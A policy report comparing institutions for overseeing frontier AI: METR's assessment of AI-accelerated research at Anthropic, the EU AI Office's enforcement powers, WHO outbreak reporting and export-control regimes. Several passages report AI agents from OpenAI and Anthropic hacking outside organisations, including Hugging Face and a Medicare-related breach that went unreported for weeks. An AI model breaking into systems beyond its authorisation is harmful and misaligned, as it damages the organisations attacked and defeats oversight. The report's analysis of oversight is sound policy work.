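METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The doubling is a rough estimate, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, which are easier for AI than most real research.

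If the central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress on such tasks during the 11 weeks of the assessment as it would once have made in 22. An inspector's report that takes about three months to write would therefore be out of date when it was finished.

### What METR could not publish

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important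 evidence it could and could not discuss.

The reason is plausible, since details of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to its competitors, and publishing them could make the danger worse. But readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way, and other experts cannot judge whether METR read it correctly.

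The same project showed what private access can reveal. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a much lower number.

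The difference mattered because of a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

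METR got its access through an agreement with Anthropic. Three other American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for an earlier study, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* summarises. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report.

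An international inspectorate would do better than METR only if it had a legal right to enter companies and report what it found. Only the United States could grant that right for the companies that matter most, and it could grant it to its own agencies much sooner. Anthropic would also worry more about competitors if the inspectors came from many countries, some with AI companies of their own. The inspectorate might have to give governments its verdict without the evidence, as METR did. A government that trusted the verdict could still start protecting its hospitals, but the verdict would be less useful for persuading a government that had reasons to doubt it.

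The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5% falls into both gaps. Moonshot built and tested it but left it out of the release, and no outside tester has published anything about it. An international body would need China's consent to examine that model and America's to examine Anthropic's internal models. Neither government is likely to admit inspectors unless the other does.

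## The EU AI Office: one regulator for 27 countries

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, in all 27 EU member states. According to Commission guidance, the rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order changes to it and take it off the European market.

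### Which models the rules cover

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than three times the threshold.

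A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), so the Office can learn of a model while it is still in training. AISI can do so only if the developer chooses to tell it.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, says a developer may argue that its model should be treated as an exception because it poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Designation can bring a small model that turns out to be dangerous under the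 rules, but only after someone notices the danger.

Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also test each model before it first goes on the market, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that they may do the testing themselves. The law does not require an outsider to examine a model before release.

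Most large developers follow the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the Office their safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it is released. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must specify who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the controls work. An engineer who notices something alarming should therefore know whom to tell.

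*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

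### From suspicion to withdrawal

Suppose a developer reports that its new model is poor at hacking, and the Scientific Panel suspects otherwise. The Office would probably begin by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogue its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when talking is not enough.

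The Office's formal powers start with a request for documents under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The board only advises, so no single government can stop a test. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that documents were insufficient.

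The EU AI Office can demand broad access to a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer may have to provide access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level its own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see which tests the evaluators run. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the result from bias, but it could rule out some of the few people who have tested frontier models before.

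If the evaluation confirms the danger, Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion.

The Act sets few deadlines for any of this, so the total time has to be estimated.

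| Step | Legal time limit | Quick case (days) | Slow case (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | Set in each request | 7 | 28 |
| Consulting the board and deciding to evaluate | None | 3 | 14 |
| Obtaining access | Set in each decision | 4 | 21 |
| Evaluating the model | None | 7 | 45 |
| Dialogue, then an order to fix or withdraw the model | None | 7 | 42 |
| Total | | 28 | 150 |

The evaluation times come from the official tests of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the other figures are assumptions. Based on these figures, the Office would take 21 to 108 days to confirm a suspicion and another 7 to 42 days to act on it. Skipping the request for documents would save one to four weeks. A fine would take longer because the developer must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, but the Commission could withdraw the model without that wait.

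The slow case would take longer than four months, the shortest lag AISI gives between closed and open-weight models in hacking. Even the quick case would have taken longer than the 11 days between Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch and the release of its weights.

In an emergency, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The second condition could be a problem, because a developer that tested its model properly and truthfully reported that it was dangerous might not have broken any rule. But the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad enough that the Commission could probably find an apparent breach if the developer released such a model without adequate safeguards.

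### The first four months

The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Probably fewer had to answer detailed questions about danger. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the requests to more than 30 companies as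 being about copyright, and says selected developers of the most advanced models received a separate set on security and safety. These developers had to explain how they would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they followed the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored use after release.

Such requests are only a preliminary step towards a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission toughened its language on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked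 outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. By early December the EU had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model, restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules.

Four months without a decision is normal for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph argues that those early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. That may work for content moderation, but Mythos 5.1 came only 84 days after Mythos 5, so a year-long case about one model would end several models later.

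Staffing also limits what the Office can do. Soares reports that in July it had 145 employees, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a similar size for the evaluation unit. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the Office was adding 38 people, but according to Soares these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If each evaluation took six people, the present safety team could run six at a time, with two people left to read model reports. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

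Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for 38 people, but it would leave the Scientific Panel or whistleblowers to notice an unexpected capability at a smaller company. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

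### Europe's wait for Mythos

The best test so far of Europe's access to a restricted model is Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners on 9 June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received it only in September, after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The negotiations began before this version existed.

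Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Then the American export order of 12 June cut the agency off. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early private testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version. The order lasted 18 days, but the Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September, 93 days after the release. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1.

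The new legal powers had existed for 39 days when the Commission confirmed the access. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory from August where necessary. But The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier crediting "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which suggests that Anthropic agreed to give access and was not ordered to. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within a week of its release, so much of the delay with Mythos seems to have been specific to Anthropic and its dealings with Washington.

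ENISA helps protect European networks, while the AI Office decides whether a developer has complied with the Act. ENISA supports the Commission's digital department, which includes the Office, so ENISA's findings could reach the Office. But the Commission has not announced that the Office itself has tested any version of Mythos.

### What binding powers can and cannot do

The clearest gain from a single regulator is that small countries get the same protection as large ones. The Office can question OpenAI on Malta's behalf without Malta needing its own hacking experts, and OpenAI answers one set of questions instead of 27. Christoph contrasts this with European data protection, where 27 national systems enforce one law and some authorities lack staff or apply it inconsistently. The AI Act provides similar evidence, because the central part of its system was ready before the national parts.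 By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about the national contact points due in August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

But binding powers do not guarantee that the Office will learn of dangerous capabilities early. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. A Commission official replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before those incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Even by the official's account, the Commission learned of the incidents from the developers, not from tests by the Office.

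A larger weakness is that the duties depend on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it may not have covered the Medicare agent. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The preamble allows this reading, because it exempts a company's own models only if they are used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the next commercial one is arguably essential to a product. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, developers have a reasonable argument for refusing the Office access to such models.

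A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, in which case the Office's strongest sanction, exclusion from the market, is no threat. Exclusion also does not protect Europeans from hacking, since a criminal elsewhere can use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon while the hospital's security staff cannot use it for defence. The sanction works mainly by giving companies that want European customers a financial reason to fix a model, which they may then do for everyone. It would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

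The American government could block the Office too. If the Commission demanded the weights of a model covered by an export order like the one in June, the developer might have to either pay an EU fine or break American law. The American government can also apply political pressure. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The researchers and campaigners who wrote to the Commission before August argued that its credibility depends on using penalties when appropriate. They are probably right about most developers, but a fine cannot make a company hand over a model that its own government forbids it to share.

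## Disease surveillance: a central health body fed by many watchers

The World Health Organization (WHO) has weaker legal powers than the EU AI Office. It cannot fine a government, and its staff need a country's permission to enter. But nearly every state is legally required to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO, and WHO may act on rumours when a state stays silent. Epidemiologists have measured the system's delays across hundreds of outbreaks, which nobody has been able to do for AI.

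### What governments must report

The duty comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and took their present form in June 2007. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event once a report reaches them, according to *IHR brief 2*, a guide to the rules. If the event could become an international emergency, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces this duty among the amended articles. The rules therefore allow up to three days between the national government learning of an event and notifying WHO, not counting the time the report takes to reach the government.

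Officials decide what to notify with a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. They must notify even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, including unexplained ones, they answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
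3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. If four nurses at one hospital die of an unknown illness within a week, the answer to the first two is yes, so the government must report the deaths before anyone knows the cause. Gomez and colleagues want AI rules to prompt action without proof in the same way. The fourth question is odder because it treats likely economic punishment as a reason to report, when that is also a government's main reason to keep quiet.

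### Rumours as evidence

Before 2007, WHO depended largely on what governments chose to tell it. The present rules let it use unofficial reports, and several networks collect them. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) describes three. ProMED is a reporting service whose expert moderators sift messages from doctors, local observers, news media and officials. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), run by Canada's public health agency, searches online news in nine languages. HealthMap does similar work in 15 languages with little human help.

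When one of these networks finds something worrying, WHO asks the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. Until recently, the rule was only that WHO "may" share it.

WHO generally keeps a state's notification confidential from other governments until it declares an emergency or another condition in the rules is met. This gives states a reason to report early, but a neighbouring country may know nothing about the event in the meantime.

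WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's formal global alarm. The Director-General must consult the affected state. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing from a committee of experts, so the state can argue and delay but has no veto. WHO can then recommend measures to every country but cannot make any country comply.

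### Three epidemics by date

SARS spread under the old rules, and H1N1 influenza and COVID-19 spread under the new ones. The days in the table are counted from the first known case.

| | SARS | H1N1 influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known case | 16 November 2002 | 24 February 2009 | 8 December 2019 |
| First informal signal | 27 November (day 11) | 1 April (day 36) | 30 December (day 22) |
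| Official information to WHO | 11 February 2003 (day 87) | 12 April (day 47) | 3 January 2020 (day 26) |
| Global alarm | 12 March (day 116) | 25 April (day 60) | 30 January (day 53) |
| Early national action | 24 March (day 128): Singapore quarantines contacts | 24 April (day 59): Mexico City closes schools | 23 January (day 46): China locks down Wuhan |

The gap between the first informal signal and official information shrank from 76 days for SARS to 11 for H1N1 and 4 for COVID-19. The gap between official information and the global alarm fell from 29 days for SARS to 13 for H1N1, then rose to 27 for COVID-19.

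With SARS, GPHIN picked up a Chinese-language report of influenza in Guangdong province within two weeks, but nobody realised it described a new disease. China told the world little even after 11 February. *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* (Horby, Pfeiffer and Oshitani, 2013) reports that the virus was causing outbreaks in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto by the time WHO issued its alert.

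Mexico was much more open in 2009. Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak's timeline in *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (2013), using official documents, news reports and two of their own notes. HealthMap circulated local stories about a "mysterious" illness in the town of La Gloria on 1 April. GPHIN alerted WHO on 10 April, and WHO's regional office asked Mexico about it on 11 April. Mexico replied on 12 April with a detailed report, and its officials already thought the outbreak might be an international emergency.

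Mexican laboratories had found influenza samples that they could not classify, because no test for the new strain existed. On 18 April, Mexican and Canadian scientists concluded that the cause of the illness was probably unrelated to influenza. But a navy laboratory in California, while trying out an experimental diagnostic device, had happened to collect a sample from a sick child. The sample had passed through two laboratories in Wisconsin to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which identified a swine virus on 14 April. On 23 April, American and Canadian laboratories found the same virus in samples from Mexico.

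Zhang and colleagues conclude that the world could have responded about a week earlier at best, and that this would not have stopped the virus from spreading. They credit better laboratories and an agreement between the three countries as well as the alert networks. Their judgement deserves some caution because one of them, Hugo López-Gatell, was Mexico's contact for WHO in 2009, and another, Celia Alpuche, ran the country's national laboratory. But the dates support the main point, since WHO knew of an outbreak 13 days before anyone could connect it to the virus in California.

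With COVID-19, most of the delay came after WHO knew of the outbreak. ProMED posted a warning on 30 December 2019, and WHO found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities the next day. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received some of them two days later. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to advise declaring an emergency, so WHO did not declare one for another week. Many governments then did little until March. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members later called February 2020 a lost month.

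### What hundreds of outbreaks show

Famous epidemics are a poor guide to how the system usually performs. In 2010, Chan and colleagues found the earliest recorded date for each stage of 281 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009, taken from WHO's public notices. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. Horby and colleagues report that the time to discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 in 2009.

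Kluberg and colleagues added 66 outbreaks from 2010 to 2014. Later studies covered Africa, five countries with very different health systems, and Thailand.

| Outbreaks | Number | Median days to detection | Median days to notification | Who receives the notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1996–2014 | 347 | 20 | 32 from the start of the outbreak | The public |
| African Region, began in 2017 | 103 | 14 | 1 from detection | WHO |
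| African Region, began in 2018 | 101 | 7 | 3 from detection | WHO |
| African Region, began in 2019 | 87 | 4 | 4 from detection | WHO |
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–2022 | 41 | 6 | 0 from detection | The responsible health authority |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 0 | 0 from detection | The responsible health authority |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies define their terms differently. A Thai clinic that told its provincial health office at once would count as having no notification delay, even if WHO never heard of the outbreak. The world figures leave out single cases and any outbreak that never appeared in WHO's notices. Of the 347 outbreaks they include, 93 were cholera.

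After the Regulations took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day, but the Regulations may not be the reason. Kluberg and colleagues tried other years as the dividing line and found the largest improvement at 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. SARS and the spread of the internet could explain an improvement at that point. The Regulations also made no significant difference to how soon the public heard about outbreaks. Progress slowed after 2009, though very long delays became rarer. An average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days before 2007, and none did afterwards.

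The median delay before discovery was 5 days in WHO's Western Pacific region and 27 in Africa. The duty to report was the same in both, so a global rule evidently could not make up for differences in clinics, laboratories and politics.

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) found that African governments detected outbreaks much sooner in 2019 than in 2017. The median length of an outbreak also fell from 131 days to 45. But governments took longer to tell WHO about outbreaks. This may be partly because officials who catch an outbreak early have less evidence and want more before they notify anyone abroad, though the study did not test this.

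The fall in detection time from 14 days to 4 probably overstates the gain. Only 184 of the study's 296 outbreaks had the dates needed to calculate detection time, and the share with those dates was lowest for 2019. The data also end in December 2019, so they would miss an outbreak that began that autumn and was detected the following spring, while one that began in 2017 had at least two years to be found.

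The type of disease also made a large difference. The median was 2 days for diseases spread by food or water and 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles. Impouma and colleagues point out that one confirmed case of cholera counts as an outbreak, whereas most vaccine-preventable diseases need several cases over a period of time. A low threshold produces earlier alarms but also more of them.

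### The 7-1-7 target

Public health agencies now have a common standard for these delays. Frieden and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and WHO has since adopted it as one of its targets. Health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days after it emerges and notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detecting it. The authority should then complete up to seven early actions within another 7 days: investigate, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, treat patients safely, protect the community, inform the public and set up a way to coordinate the work.

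*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to the 41 events from five countries. About 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response, but only 27% met all three. The countries themselves chose the events to represent the risks they faced, so these percentages do not describe outbreaks in general. Several members of the team also worked for Resolve to Save Lives, an organisation that promotes the target.

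The study is more useful for finding where time is lost. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often stalled at the district and provincial level. WHO's headquarters could not solve either problem by acting faster.

Thailand offers much broader evidence. In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) examined all the eligible events in the national database over 18 months. Half met the full target, while the rates for the separate stages were 85%, 73% and 83%. If the stages were independent, about 52% of events would pass all three (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83), so a process can miss its full target about half the time even when each stage is fairly reliable.

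Thai law requires health workers to report 13 especially dangerous diseases within three hours, and 95% of those events met the one-day target for notification. Only 71% met the target for detection, because doctors cannot report a disease they have not recognised. The health ministry's staff were measuring their own performance, but they did report some poor results, including that none of the events in hotels met the full target. In an earlier pilot, officials traced a delay at a camp to aid workers who had contacted local health staff through the wrong channel, much as OpenAI wrote to a public inbox after the Medicare breach.

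### Omicron and the price of candour

South Africa followed the Regulations in November 2021. Its scientists found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November, 15 days after doctors took the earliest known sample. The scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States soon introduced their own restrictions.

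South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in sequencing viruses. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before any country banned flights. Britain removed the last African countries from its list on 15 December, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month.

Governments had some reason to want a few days to prepare for a variant they knew almost nothing about, but the bans fell on the country that reported it, not on every country that had it. Under the Regulations, states are supposed to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and justify stricter measures to WHO, but WHO can only ask them to reconsider. Nobody can count the governments that later held back a report because of what happened to South Africa, since there is no record of reports that were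 successfully concealed.

The same incentive exists in AI. After a report of a narrow flaw in June 2026, the Commerce Department's order cost Anthropic 18 days of sales of its newest public model. A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss may reasonably fear a similar loss.

### The system in late 2026

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, after COVID-19. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and say that states should consult WHO when they know too little about an event to notify it. They took effect for most countries in September 2025. WHO (2024) gave 19 September 2026 as the date for states not covered by a 2022 amendment. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

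WHO's members also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it cannot open for signature until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines and medicines. Poorer countries want a reliable share of those products in return for samples. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators still had not agreed on what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen. They now aim to finish the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

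The system has failed to catch a large Ebola outbreak early. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. A provincial laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative because the test did not detect Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the common Ebola virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa used other methods and confirmed the outbreak on 15 May. In its first notice, WHO (2026) reported 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths by that date.

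Estimates of when the outbreak began kept moving back.

| Date of estimate (2026) | Estimated start |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | First known suspected case on 24 April |
| 20 May | About two months earlier, so roughly mid-March |
| 10 August | February |

The first notice described a "four-week detection gap", although its own dates give about three weeks. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reported the second estimate. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) attributed the third, based on genetic sequencing, to WHO's regional director. If the outbreak began in February, it spread for 66 to 93 days before the alert. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) notes that the exact date is still in dispute. But Bhadelia (2026) argues that deaths among health workers at several sites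 already pointed to a long period of hidden spread.

WHO acted quickly once it had confirmation. The Director-General declared an emergency the next day, before the expert committee had met. According to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*, no emergency had been declared that way before. WHO also urged all other countries to keep their borders open. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compared the outbreak with five earlier ones and found that detection was slow but the early response was fairly prompt.

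The early response did not make up for the lost months. By 17 November the outbreak had reached 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Armed conflict, strikes by unpaid health workers and the lack of a vaccine also helped the virus spread, so late detection explains only part of the toll.

Some critics blame the delay on American cuts in foreign aid and CDC staff, while others blame WHO for sharing the first alert too slowly. The slow alert can explain at most the ten days between 5 and 15 May. The cuts might explain more, but nobody has shown how much sooner the old programmes would have found the virus. Early patients' symptoms resembled malaria and typhoid, and the local test would have missed the virus in any case.

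### How far the comparison with AI holds

An outbreak leaves evidence that no government fully controls, such as clinic visits, funerals and local news reports, and ProMED and HealthMap can find it. A model that can break into networks but has not yet done so may leave no evidence outside its developer's records. Hugging Face could report a break-in by OpenAI's agents because it was the victim. Informal networks might therefore catch AI incidents sooner, but would do little to find capabilities that nobody has used.

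Working out afterward when a danger first appeared is also harder with AI. Viruses mutate as they spread, so scientists can estimate when an outbreak began from the differences between samples. Testers can do something similar with a model only by running a new test on an old copy, which could prove that a capability existed at a certain date. If the model is closed, the developer must have kept the copy and be willing to share it.

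AI has a large advantage over disease surveillance because far fewer places need watching. Mexico's national system receives weekly reports from nearly all of the country's more than 19,000 hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. A central AI office could cover most frontier models with reports from perhaps a dozen companies. But developers, unlike doctors reporting measles, would be reporting faults in their own products, so a national government that merely passed on their reports would add little.

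AI tests can produce false negatives much like those in Ituri, where the standard test missed a rarer virus. A benchmark for known hacking techniques can give a reassuring score to a model that has learned a new one. In both 2009 and 2026, better-equipped laboratories belonging to national governments, not WHO, corrected the first results. This is evidence for a central office that collects warnings and sends hard cases to strong national testers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an international body should test models itself.

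The 7-1-7 target would have exposed the failures in the Medicare case. It defines detection as the first record of an event in any system, including a company's. OpenAI recorded the breach 54 days after it happened, against a target of 7 days, and informed Services Australia 29 days later, against a target of 1 day.

Seven days would be too slow a target for some models. An outbreak usually starts with one patient and takes weeks to reach thousands, whereas a company can give millions of people access to a new model on the day of release. If the model is closed, the company can also withdraw it from everyone in an evening, as Anthropic did in June, which no health authority can do with a virus. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so a useful deadline for detecting its dangers would have to fall before release.

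## Export controls: how allies agree on what to withhold

Export controls test how fast several governments can act together on a danger, while disease surveillance mostly tests how fast they can find one. Governments need to act together because a country that refuses to sell a dangerous technology achieves little if the buyer can get it elsewhere. Western governments have tried two designs since 1949. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) let any member block a sensitive sale to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, sets common lists of what to control but lets the exporting country decide on each sale.

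### Two kinds of veto

Seventeen countries, most of them in NATO, agreed in 1993 to close CoCom, which ended in March 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement with about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Members kept secret lists of nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Every member had to agree before an item could be added.

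A company that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country applied to its own government. The government could decide alone on the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, but had to ask the other members for an exception for the rest. The other members had 18 days to decide, plus two weeks if they could not agree, and a single objection stopped the sale. Because the members made these decisions together, they all learned of a refusal at once.

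The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in September 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), it targets no particular country. Members revise its control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. A member that refuses to sell a "sensitive" item to a non-member should tell the others within 30 days and must do so within 60. For ordinary items, it reports refusals only twice a year, in aggregate.

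Suppose one member refuses a sale on 1 March. The buyer can apply to another member the next day. Members have 60 days to report a refusal, so the second government might not hear of it until 30 April. Even then, it may approve the sale as long as it informs the others within 60 days.

CoCom gave each member a veto, as Wassenaar does, but with opposite effects. In CoCom, one objection blocked the sale of a listed machine to the Soviet Union, whereas in Wassenaar, one objection keeps an item off the control list, so sales continue. CoCom's members could also block new listings, but they shared an adversary. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) distinguishes closed groups of like-minded states from open ones whose members may have conflicting aims, and Wassenaar is an open group. An international AI body would also have to choose what its members could veto. It would err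 towards caution if any member could delay a model's release, but it would tend to issue too few warnings if every member had to approve them.

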